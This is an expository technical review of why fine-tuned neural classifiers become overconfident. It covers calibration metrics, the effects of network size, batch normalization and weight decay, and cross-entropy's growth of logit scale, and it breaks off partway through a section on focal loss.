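# Overconfidence in Fine-Tuned Neural Classifiers and Its Causes in Training

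## What it means for a classifier to be overconfident

A neural classifier is a network that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It might sort support messages by department, or photographs by the kind of object they show. It gives each class a probability, and the probability of the class it picks is its confidence. People use confidence to decide which answers to act on and which to check by hand. A classifier is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy, for instance when it gives each answer in a batch 0.95 confidence but only 85% of them are right. Many modern networks are overconfident, and researchers disagree about which part of training causes this.

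### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of the network produces one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling all three logits leaves the top class the same but raises its probability to 0.87. So a network can become much more confident without changing any of its answers, just because its logits have grown. Temperature scaling, the usual fix, shrinks the logits by dividing them all by one fitted number. Because the probabilities depend on exponentials of the logits, even modest differences between logits can produce high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified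 and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

Few text classifiers are now trained from scratch. Pretraining first trains a network on a large body of general text, and fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples of one task. For example, Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned Laya, a network of about 395 million parameters that picks one of several options described in words, on at most 2,818 labelled messages. Its accuracy on 1,065 new items from the same source rose from 69.4% to 86.9%. Fine-tuning typically uses far fewer labelled examples than the network has parameters, which matters for the argument over what causes overconfidence.

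### What cross-entropy rewards

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to lower a loss, which is nearly always cross-entropy, also known as negative log-likelihood (NLL). Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class, averaged over the examples. With natural logarithms, the loss on an example is 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, 0.11 when it is 0.9, and 4.6 when it is 0.01, so cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

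In principle, this loss therefore discourages overconfidence. Suppose the network gives the same output for every input in a group, and 90% of those inputs belong to the first class. If it assigns that class a probability of 0.9, the average loss is 0.325. At 0.99 the loss is 0.470, and at 0.7 it is 0.441. The average loss is minimized only when the predicted probability equals the true frequency, and a loss with this property is called strictly proper.

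However, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) stress in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that this guarantee concerns the best of all possible predictors, while actual training searches a restricted family. In their counterexample, one class is spread evenly over the numbers from −3 to 1 and the other evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability of the upper class is 0 below −1, 0.5 where the classes overlap, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, and the curve with the lowest cross-entropy gives the wrong probabilities along much of its length. Deep networks can fit far more complicated curves, but training lowers their loss on the training examples. A big network may classify all of those correctly, and the loss is then lowest when it gives the true class a probability of 1.

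### Calibration, reliability diagrams and ECE

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy at every level: of the answers it gives at 0.8, 80% are right, and likewise at 0.6 or 0.95. If $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence, the condition is

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p.$$

Calibration describes groups of answers. Brom (2026) argues in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that we cannot infer from it whether any single answer is correct. A message that a classifier sends to the billing department with a confidence of 0.97 either is a billing message or isn't. Calibration also depends on the population of inputs, so a classifier that is calibrated on one kind of text may not be calibrated on another.

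A reliability diagram compares a classifier's confidence with its accuracy. It groups the test answers into bins by confidence, for example ten bins of width 0.1, and shows the accuracy in each bin as a bar. If the classifier is calibrated, the tops of the bars follow the diagonal. Bars below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, since fewer answers are right than the confidence implies, and bars above it indicate underconfidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) presents diagrams for two image classifiers working on the same hundred classes. The bars for a five-layer network of 1990s design stayed close to the diagonal, while those for a 110-layer network fell well below it, although the 110-layer network was more accurate. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a bar that is out of line with its neighbours may be based on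 only a few answers.

Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number. With $n$ answers in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$, it is the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

Some papers report ECE as a fraction and others as a percentage, so 0.07 and 7% are the same error. Because the formula takes absolute values, ECE alone does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence; to tell them apart, one compares average confidence with overall accuracy. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and Brom notes that it comes out too high when bins hold few items, because absolute values prevent chance gaps in different bins from cancelling. For example, if a perfectly calibrated classifier has ten answers in a bin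 at confidence 0.9, often eight or ten will be right instead of nine, and chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.07 in that bin. Small differences in ECE on small test sets therefore mean little.

Khan and Misri's encoder had an ECE of 7.0% after fine-tuning on all the labels, even though its training loss was meant to encourage calibration and the procedure ended by refitting the temperatures. With only 143 labelled messages, their normal short training gave an ECE of 6.7%. Training on the same messages for as many updates as the full set receives raised ECE to 20.6%, while accuracy rose by 1.9 points, which could be chance. This was a single run, but noise in the bins is unlikely to explain so large an increase. In general, according to *No Free Efficiency* (2026), higher confidence makes an already overconfident bin worse only when accuracy in that bin rises by less than confidence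 does.

### Why a calibrated classifier can still be useless

Discrimination, a property related to calibration, is how well a classifier's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of how high the confidence is overall. Two classifiers that each label 900 of 1,000 items correctly can differ in both properties.

| Classifier | Confidence | Items | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
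| A | 0.90 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| B | 0.99 | 800 | 760 | 40 |
| B | 0.90 | 200 | 140 | 60 |

Classifier A is perfectly calibrated. It assigns a confidence of 0.90 to every input and is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is zero. Classifier B is overconfident in both of its groups. It assigns 0.99 to 80% of inputs and is right on 95% of them, and it assigns 0.90 to the rest and is right on 70% of them. This gives B an ECE of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.072, a much worse ECE than A's.

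The usual measure of discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average. Every comparison for A is a tie, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5 and its confidence can't help find its 100 errors. For B, there are 900 × 100 = 90,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 760 × 60 = 45,600 of them, and 38,800 are ties. Adding half the ties gives an AUROC of (45,600 + 19,400) / 90,000, or about 0.72.

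B's problem is also much easier to fix than A's. Replacing 0.99 with 0.95 and 0.90 with 0.70 calibrates B and keeps its ranking intact. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) proves more generally that no strictly increasing rescaling of the scores changes the AUROC. Rescaling therefore cannot improve A's ranking, because it cannot separate answers that all have the same score.

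Cross-entropy combines the two properties in one number. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) uses a decomposition of any proper loss into calibration error and refinement error, which is the loss that remains after the probabilities have been remapped as well as possible. If the example is a two-class task with mistakes spread evenly over both classes, A's NLL is 0.325, all of it refinement error, while B's is 0.345, with 0.281 from refinement error and 0.064 from calibration error. B therefore has a slightly higher loss than A as it stands, but would have a lower one after correction. Berta and colleagues also found that the two errors reach their minimums at different points in training, so stopping at the lowest total loss is a compromise.

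Real classifiers mostly resemble B. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a network for the hundred-class image task had an average confidence of 66% on its wrong answers, yet its AUROC was 87%. On film reviews, the corresponding numbers were 74% and 82%. Brom measured AUROCs from 80% to 96% for Laya and a commercial rival.

Some models also behave almost like A, at least when they write out their confidence as a number. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, asked a model of about two billion parameters to name the food in a photograph and state its confidence. The stated confidence averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 under every condition, including severe darkness, where accuracy fell to 22%. On heavily blurred photographs, the model was right 92% of the time, which was close to its stated confidence, so ECE would not have revealed that the stated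 confidence had an AUROC of only 0.50. The probabilities the same model gave to the words of its answers reached an AUROC of 0.95. With a hundred photographs per condition, these AUROCs rest on about eight errors, and the interval around the 0.50 runs from 0.30 to 0.70.

### Labels for a larger model

The difference matters when a small model labels data for a larger one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small pretrained models on true labels, then used them as weak supervisors by training much stronger models on their predictions. The stronger models outperformed their supervisors but agreed with them more often than the supervisors were right, a sign that they had learned some of the mistakes. An obvious remedy is to remove bad labels before training, which depends on discrimination. Of the 800 labels with the highest confidence from Classifier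 B, 95% are right. Classifier A's confidence gives no basis for choosing among its labels, so about 90% of any 800 will be right. Choosing the labeller by ECE would therefore favour Classifier A and double the share of errors.

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports a similar result. They trained a separate small network to score each weak label from the supervisor's internal activations, then kept the labels with the highest scores. The scores had an ECE of 0.14 on one set of mathematics problems and only 0.02 on chess puzzles, but 95% of the kept labels were right in both cases. Good ranking does not ensure that the kept labels are right either. On a different set of mathematics problems, the AUROC was almost the same as on the first (0.83 against 0.84), but only 69% of the kept labels were right. That percentage also depends on how many labels were right to begin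 with and how many are kept.

Calibration matters again when someone relies on the probabilities. A person who keeps the 800 answers to which B assigns 0.99 expects 8 errors but gets 40. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained the stronger model on the supervisor's probabilities, not just on its chosen classes, so an inflated 0.99 becomes the stronger model's target. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives theoretical bounds that relate the stronger model's calibration error to the weaker model's.

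### The dispute over causes

Guo and colleagues linked overconfidence to large networks with little regularization (the penalties that keep weights small). Such networks can keep lowering cross-entropy by raising their confidence after they classify the training set correctly, so it is unclear whether the size or the loss is more to blame. Błasiok and colleagues emphasized scarce data, because minimizing loss on a small training set until the network fits it perfectly is very different from minimizing loss on new inputs. Pretraining on huge amounts of text may help, but it does not always prevent overconfidence. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, found fine-tuned language networks well calibrated on familiar data, whereas Khan and Misri's encoder was also pretrained and was still overconfident.

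## The case that larger, less regularized networks are more overconfident

In 2017, Guo and colleagues were trying to explain why neural networks had become poorly calibrated, when twelve years earlier they had seemed to need no correction. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, compared ten kinds of classifier on eight two-class problems, such as telling one group of letters from another. They trained every model on 4,000 cases and drew reliability diagrams from thousands of others. Boosted decision trees gave too many probabilities near the middle of the range, and naive Bayes, which treats the input attributes as independent, gave too many near 0 and 1. The neural networks' probabilities stayed close to the observed frequencies, and recalibrating them with another 1,000 cases made them slightly worse.

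Those networks were small by later standards, and their inputs were tables with at most 200 columns. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana also trained networks of many sizes, but each diagram shows only the best-calibrated one for that problem. Their result therefore shows that a well-chosen network could be calibrated, not that most were. Large size did not seem to harm accuracy either. In *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, Caruana, Lawrence and Giles found that networks with far more capacity than they needed still did well on new data if training stopped early.

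Guo and colleagues (2017) plotted reliability diagrams for two image classifiers, the five-layer LeNet and a 110-layer ResNet. Both were trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in a hundred classes. LeNet misclassified 44.9% of the test images and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85%. The ResNet misclassified only 27.8%, but its ECE was 16.53%.

As a share of the maximum possible ECE, the ResNet's overconfidence was far greater than LeNet's on both CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so a network that is overconfident throughout has an ECE no higher than its error rate. On CIFAR-10, the ECEs differed much less than on CIFAR-100, at 4.6% for the ResNet and 3.02% for LeNet. But the ResNet's error rate was only 6.2%, so its ECE was 74% of that limit, against 19% for LeNet. On CIFAR-100, the shares were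 59% for the ResNet and 11% for LeNet.

### Depth and width

LeNet and the ResNet differ in many ways besides depth, including layer design and training recipe, so Guo and colleagues ran four experiments that each changed one thing.

The first two experiments varied the size of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. A ResNet stacks many convolutional layers and adds the input of each block to its output, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Each convolutional layer applies a set of filters, small grids of weights that slide across the image and respond to local patterns. One experiment varied the number of layers, with 64 filters in each, and the other varied the number of filters per layer in a 14-layer network. ECE grew substantially with depth and with width, even though larger networks tended to make fewer errors. The smallest networks were already somewhat miscalibrated.

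They argue that a larger network can reduce the training loss further by raising its confidence on examples it already classifies correctly. This makes it more confident on average, including on new inputs it gets wrong. In their training curves, test NLL rose while test error was still falling. They concluded that large networks do overfit, but in their probabilities rather than their predicted classes. This would explain how networks could become more accurate and less calibrated at the same time.

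### Batch normalization

The third experiment concerned batch normalization, a step that keeps the scale of a network's internal signals steady during training. For each unit, it takes the activation $a$, subtracts the mean $\mu$ over the current batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$. It then applies a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$, both learned:

$$\hat{a} = \gamma \, \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

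Guo and colleagues trained a six-layer convolutional network with and without batch normalization. Batch normalization slightly improved accuracy but worsened calibration, and this held at both low and high learning rates.

They could not pinpoint how batch normalization affects the final predictions. It may simply make the training set easier to fit, in which case the extra confidence would arise the same way as in larger networks. Comparing networks with and without batch normalization at equal training loss would test this, but they reported no such comparison.

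Whether batch normalization increases or reduces overconfidence may depend on where in the network it is applied. *Improving Model Accuracy for Imbalanced Image Classification Tasks* (2020) found a much lower ECE after adding a batch normalization layer at the end of an image classifier. The classifier's probabilities then levelled off around 0.5. For two images that the original network had misclassified, the probability of the true class rose from 0.11 to 0.51 and from 0.15 to 0.64. Normalizing this close to the output limits how far apart the logits can spread, so the result doesn't contradict the one for hidden layers. It does mean that "batch normalization causes overconfidence" is too broad.

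### Weight decay

Weight decay penalizes large weights. In its classic form, training minimizes the cross-entropy loss $L$ plus a multiple of the sum of the squared weights:

$$L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert w \rVert^2$$

A simple case shows why a weight penalty should restrain confidence. Suppose a two-class network classifies every training example correctly, and its margin on each one equals a single weight $w$. The loss is then $\ln(1 + e^{-w})$, which keeps falling as $w$ grows, so without a penalty the confidence approaches 1. With a penalty, the best $w$ is finite. Penalty strengths $\lambda$ of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 give confidence of about 0.995, 0.966 and 0.84, but the predicted classes stay the same. If the network is right on 90% of new inputs, the two weaker penalties leave it overconfident and the strongest makes it underconfident.

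Weight decay had become less popular by 2017, partly because batch normalization seemed to make it unnecessary. The best 2015 models for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, used about a tenth as much weight decay as earlier models. Guo and colleagues varied the amount of weight decay in a 110-layer ResNet whose only other regularization was batch normalization and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images).

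Classification error was lowest at an intermediate amount of weight decay and rose on either side. ECE kept falling well past that amount and rose slightly at the very end of the range, which they suggested might be because such a strong penalty interferes with training. This difference is perhaps their most useful result in practice, because developers usually choose weight decay by accuracy and would therefore use too little for calibration.

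*Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) also reports that networks with large weights tended to be less calibrated. *Socrates Loss* (2026), which proposes an alternative to cross-entropy, compared weight sizes under the two losses. Under cross-entropy, the weights grew sharply at about the point in training when miscalibration began. This timing fits the account of Guo and colleagues, although longer training could be causing both changes.

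### Later tests of weight decay

Later work supports the finding that more weight decay improves calibration, but only up to a point. Joo and Chung (2020), in *Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty*, suspected that the usual rate for ResNets, 0.0001, was too low to have much effect. Raising it to as much as 0.001 improved both NLL and ECE on new data. Beyond that, further gains came with lower accuracy, and at 0.003 or higher all the weights collapsed to zero.

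ECE alone would not reveal the collapse. A collapsed network with a hundred equally common classes would give each class a probability of 1%, be right about 1% of the time, and have an ECE close to zero.

Joo and Chung also found that, at every rate that avoided collapse, the typical size of the logits was still much larger than it would have been after temperature scaling. Penalizing the logits directly worked better. On CIFAR-100, a penalty on their squared size cut the ECE of a 50-layer ResNet from 13.95% to 5.52%, averaged over five runs, and raised accuracy from 74.6% to 75.8%. The number of layers and filters stayed the same, so although size may make overconfidence easier, a large network trained with cross-entropy need not be so overconfident.

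Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) ran the newest test, which covers more kinds of network. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* mainly studies how to tune groups of networks together, but it also reports the average results of the individual networks. They trained these networks both without weight decay and with the amount that gave the lowest NLL on held-out data. The last column of the table divides ECE by the error rate to show how close each network came to the ceiling.

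| Task and network | Weight decay | Error | ECE | ECE / error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, wide ResNet | None | 8.1% | 5.8% | 0.72 |
| | Tuned | 4.9% | 1.2% | 0.24 |
| Chemical graphs, graph network | None | 19.0% | 14.3% | 0.75 |
| | Tuned | 20.1% | 4.2% | 0.21 |
| News articles, recurrent network | None | 12.1% | 10.3% | 0.85 |
| | Tuned | 10.0% | 4.5% | 0.45 |
| Forest-cover records, plain network | None | 3.3% | 0.7% | 0.22 |
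| | Tuned | 3.4% | 0.3% | 0.09 |

Tuned weight decay lowered ECE on all four tasks. On two of them error rose slightly, so better accuracy cannot explain the improvement. Fredsgaard and Schmidt also tried the somewhat smaller amounts of decay that worked best across a whole group of networks. For the graph network, moving from the smaller amount to the larger lowered ECE from 5.1% to 4.2% but raised error from 19.3% to 20.1%. The pattern was the same for the plain network. Guo and colleagues had found this conflict between accuracy and calibration in a single ResNet.

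However, more regularization doesn't reduce calibration error in every kind of model. *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) links an $L_2$ penalty to small calibration error in theory. Its experiments used kernel methods, which predict from similarities between examples, to recalibrate existing probabilities. In these experiments, a stronger penalty tended to raise the calibration error, and results were unstable when the penalty was too small or too large. Calibration error can evidently come from constraining a model too much as well as too little.

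### How normalization changes what weight decay does

The evidence for weight decay is good, but the reason it works is less clear than the one-weight example suggests. With batch normalization, smaller weights don't necessarily produce smaller logits. If all the weights feeding a normalized unit double, then $a$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ also double, and $\hat{a}$ stays the same. Shrinking those weights therefore does not directly change the network's output.

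Weight decay changes how a network learns even when the output doesn't depend on the length of a weight vector. In that case, halving the length doubles the gradient. The same learning rate then produces a step twice as large on a vector half as long, so the relative change is four times as big. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) builds on this idea and treats weight decay as a control on the "effective" learning rate. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) found that almost all of the regularizing effect came from applying decay to layers with batch normalization, where shrinking the weights should not affect the output.

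These two papers are about learning and accuracy, so they don't settle what happens to confidence. But they complicate the interpretation of Guo and colleagues' fourth experiment, because its 110-layer ResNet used batch normalization. Some of the improvement in ECE may have come from smaller weights in the final layer, which produces the logits and usually has no normalization after it. The rest may have come from a change in the effective learning rate. Guo and colleagues varied normalization and weight decay separately, in different networks, so their experiments cannot show how the two interact. Joo and Chung's finding that weight decay left the logits too large also suggests that weight decay controls confidence only indirectly.

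### Size and data move together

Guo and colleagues wrote that larger capacity and weaker regularization were closely related to miscalibration, but that they could not claim causality. Later writers have often been less careful about this distinction. Wang's (2023) survey, *Calibration in Deep Learning*, states that deeper and wider networks have higher calibration errors, though it also lists limited data among the causes.

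The evidence on size was also narrow. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) points out that the experiments on architecture varied only the depth and width of a ResNet. Newer image models differ in other ways. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that the right level of confidence depends on the model and the dataset.

A more serious problem is that the networks grew while the training set stayed the same. Every network trained on CIFAR-100 had 45,000 training images, so each increase in size reduced the number of images per weight. For example, a layer of 64 filters of the usual three by three pixels has 36,864 weights if its input comes from another such layer, and doubling the width of both layers raises this to 147,456. The experiments show that a larger network trained on the same data is more overconfident, but the results would be the same if the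 cause were too little data for the network.

Guo and colleagues' other results suggest that depth alone is a poor predictor of calibration error. A three-layer network trained on 9,034 documents to sort news posts into 20 categories had an ECE of 8.0%, while a 152-layer ResNet trained on 1.3 million ImageNet images had an ECE of 5.5%. Their error rates were similar, at 20.1% and 22.3%. The tasks differ, so the comparison can't establish that the amount of training data caused the gap in ECE, but the shallower network's higher ECE is hard to explain by depth.

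Fredsgaard and Schmidt's results support the same conclusion. Without weight decay, the graph network had the highest ECE, though it had only 24,204 parameters and 3,288 training examples. The wide ResNet, with about 2.7 million parameters, had a much lower ECE, and the network for forest-cover records, a dataset of about 581,000 rows, had the lowest. Differences in error explain part of this, since the graph task was much harder, but the forest-cover network was also furthest from its ceiling. Parameters per example don't predict the order either, since the ResNet had about 54 and the graph network about 7, yet both reached roughly three quarters of the ceiling.

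*The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) reports that deep networks are typically calibrated on their training examples. On new data, calibration error grew by no more than the gap between test error and training error. A smaller network, more data, or heavier data augmentation can narrow that gap. On this view, size affects calibration when it lets a network do much better on its training examples than on new ones.

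## How cross-entropy training keeps raising confidence after errors stop falling

The extra confidence that Guo and colleagues described in large networks follows from the form of cross-entropy, so it can arise in a network of any size that fits its training data.

### A larger scale always lowers the training loss

Suppose that an example belongs to class $y$, and that training multiplies all of the network's logits by a scale $s$. The loss on the example is then

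$$\ell(s) = \ln\Bigl(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-s(z_y - z_j)}\Bigr)$$

If the network classifies the example correctly, every difference $z_y - z_j$ is positive. Each exponential shrinks as $s$ grows, so the loss keeps falling towards zero but never reaches it. Increasing $s$ doesn't change the predicted class. If the network gets the example wrong, the example's margin (the logit of the true class minus the highest other logit) is negative. At large $s$, the loss then rises by roughly the absolute value of the margin for each unit increase in $s$.

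A network that makes no training errors therefore has no best scale as far as its training loss is concerned. Larger is always better. On test data, where some answers are wrong, there is a best scale. Take a two-class task in which the margin before scaling is +1 on 90% of the test items and −1 on the other 10%. The average test loss is

$$0.9 \ln(1 + e^{-s}) + 0.1 \ln(1 + e^{s})$$

| Scale $s$ | Confidence | Loss on right answers | Loss on wrong answers | Average NLL |
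|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.413 |
| 2.2 | 0.900 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.325 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 0.507 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 10.000 | 1.000 |

Accuracy is 90% in every row. The test loss is lowest at $s = \ln 9$, or about 2.2, where confidence is also 0.90. As $s$ increases beyond that point, the loss on right answers can fall only slightly further, while the loss on wrong answers grows without limit. In this example, the slope of the test loss equals confidence minus accuracy, so the test loss starts to rise exactly when the network becomes overconfident.

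The slope of the training loss, by contrast, is $-1/(1+e^s)$, which is always negative but shrinks quickly in magnitude as $s$ grows. Gradient descent on $s$ with a learning rate of 1 would take about 140 steps to raise $s$ from 2.2 to 5 and about 22,000 to raise it from 5 to 10. With plain gradient descent, overconfidence should therefore appear quickly and then grow slowly.

All of this depends on the network making no training errors. If 10% of the training items also had a margin of −1, and the network could not correct them, the training loss would be lowest at $\ln 9$.

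### Rising test loss in real networks

Guo and colleagues found this pattern in a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. They cut the learning rate tenfold at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and both test error and test NLL dropped immediately. NLL then rose for the rest of training, while test error fell from 29% to 27%. Unlike the network in the example, this one was still becoming more accurate, so training must have been moving the boundaries between classes as well as enlarging the logits.

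Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and tracked the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on right and wrong answers separately. Test NLL began to climb after epoch 150, when the learning rate first dropped. All of the increase came from wrong answers, since NLL on right answers kept falling. By epoch 300 the network classified every training image correctly, yet its confidence in some of them rose into the highest bin over the next 50 epochs. The finished network gave 96% of the test images a confidence above 0.99 and was wrong on 3.3% of those.

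Part of the rise in loss among wrong answers could be a selection effect. Test error fell from about 7.3% to 5.0% over the same period, and the network probably learned to classify the images it had been least wrong about. The remaining errors would then have a higher average loss even if the loss on each had not changed. But selection cannot explain why the average loss over the whole test set rose. Temperature scaling gives more direct evidence that the scale of the logits caused the rise. Dividing the finished network's logits by 2.5 cut its test NLL from 0.412 to 0.204 without changing any of its answers.

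Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?*, derive an exact way to separate the two changes. They write the logits as a scale $s$ times a set of normalized logits. The average loss $R$ then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = D - \Omega \, \frac{ds}{dt}$$

where $D$ is the effect of changes in the normalized logits. For each item, $\Omega$ takes the normalized logit of the true class minus the probability-weighted average of all the normalized logits, and then averages this over the items. In the two-class example, $\Omega$ is simply accuracy minus confidence. Growth in scale therefore lowers the loss of an underconfident network and raises the loss of an overconfident one. Only the changes in $D$ can alter a predicted class.

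Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained network on artificial data in which each example had some features shared with other examples and some unique to it. The average loss on held-out data rose from a low of 0.900 to 2.555, while accuracy rose from 58.7% to 64.3%. Accuracy held steady or rose in 12 of the 15 runs. The researchers did not measure the two terms during training, so growth in scale is a likely but unproven explanation for the rise in loss.

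Something similar happens in language models trained repeatedly on the same text. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) followed a model of about a billion parameters through 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The NLL of the correct answers to multiple-choice questions rose, but the NLL of the wrong answers rose more, so accuracy kept improving. The comparison with a classifier is loose because these losses are on pieces of text rather than on fixed classes.

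Changing the loss function shows how much of the growth is due to cross-entropy. In the very small networks of *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026), training with cross-entropy produced logits about 15 times as large as training with squared error. Squared error stops the growth by giving the logits a finite target, usually 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. But stopping the growth does not calibrate a network. Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) point out in *Too Sharp, Too Sure* that a ten-class network that hit these targets exactly would have a confidence of only about 0.23, even if every answer were right.

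### What weight decay controls in a normalized network

The scale $s$ plays the same part as the single weight in the earlier example of weight decay, so a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}s^2$ gives the training loss a lowest point. If every training item has a margin of +1 before scaling, the best $s$ satisfies

$$\lambda s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{s}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.001$, $s$ is about 5.25 and the test NLL in the example is 0.530. With $\lambda = 0.05$, $s$ is about 2.13 and the test NLL is 0.325, almost the lowest possible. The ideal $\lambda$ is about 0.045 here, but it would be about 0.017 if only 5% of the test answers were wrong. The training set contains no errors, so it can't be used to tell which value is right, and choosing the penalty requires held-out data.

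Weight decay acts on $s$ only indirectly. Because rescaling the weights in front of a batch normalization step leaves the output unchanged, the loss is flat along the direction in which those weights get longer, so the gradient must be perpendicular to them. By Pythagoras' theorem, each perpendicular step makes the weights slightly longer, while weight decay makes them shorter, and eventually the two effects balance. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, gives the ratio of gradient length to weight length at which this happens, for a learning rate $\eta$:

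$$\frac{\lVert g \rVert}{\lVert w \rVert} = \sqrt{\frac{2\lambda}{\eta}}$$

In normalized layers, weight decay controls the effective learning rate, which is how far each step turns the weight vector. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, each step of plain gradient descent moves the weights by about 0.45% of their length. Ten times as much weight decay raises this to 1.4%.

The last layer is different because usually nothing normalizes the logits. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) applies the scale argument to this layer. Enlarging the layer's weights and biases by a small fraction enlarges the logits by the same fraction, which lowers the loss on every correctly classified item. As the network gets more training items right, the gradient steps increasingly point along the existing weights. Weight decay therefore directly opposes cross-entropy here, as the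 penalty on $s$ does in the example.

Once a network classifies every training item correctly, cross-entropy cannot limit the size of its weights. This contradicts the suggestion in *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* (2025) that the loss already limits weight size in networks without normalization.

Weight decay also seems to shrink the output layer, whose weights directly scale the logits, less than other layers. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) compared two normalized layers with an unnormalized output layer under four amounts of weight decay, and the weights of the normalized layers shrank much more. This may help explain why Joo and Chung found that logits were still too large at every usable rate of weight decay.

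However, longer weights in the last layer are not the whole cause of large logits. Hedges (2025), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*, removed the part of each training step that points along a layer's own weights, so training could not lower the loss simply by lengthening them. If lengthening were the main source of overconfidence, this change should have removed most of it. Over 20 runs of an 18-layer ResNet on a tenth of CIFAR-10, average confidence fell only from 0.920 to 0.914, and accuracy was 75% with or without the change. ECE fell from 16.8% to 16.1%, which could be due to chance. In five runs of a wider network, the highest logit fell much further, from 12.1 to 8.7 on average, but ECE still fell only from 14% to 12%.

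One possible reason is that batch normalization already makes the steps perpendicular in most layers of a ResNet, so the method changes little outside the last one. The steps can also enlarge the logits by turning the weights, so the features entering the last layer align better with the weights of the predicted class. The features can grow too. Mukhoti and colleagues found larger features in their cross-entropy network than in networks trained with a different loss. The scale $s$ in the example represents all of these changes.

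### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the target that the network has to match. It gives the true class a target of $1 - \alpha$ instead of 1 and divides $\alpha$ equally among the other classes. The loss on an item is then lowest at a finite margin:

$$m = \ln \frac{(1 - \alpha)(K - 1)}{\alpha}$$

With two classes and $\alpha = 0.05$, this margin is 2.94 and the confidence is 0.95. If the logits grow further, the training loss rises, even when every answer is right.

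The drawback is that $\alpha$ sets the same confidence for easy and hard training items and is not tied to accuracy on new data. In the example with 90% accuracy, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 would be exactly right, while 0.05 would leave the network somewhat overconfident. A classifier that is right 99% of the time would become underconfident with either value.

### Focal loss

Focal loss keeps the target at 1 but gives less weight to items that the network already classifies confidently. If $p$ is the probability of the true class, the loss is

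$$-(1 - p)^{\gamma} \ln p$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive number chosen in advance. Mukhoti and colleagues prove that its gradient in the last layer equals the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

$$g(p, \gamma) = (1 - p)^{\gamma} - \gamma \, p \, (1 - p)^{\gamma - 1} \ln p$$

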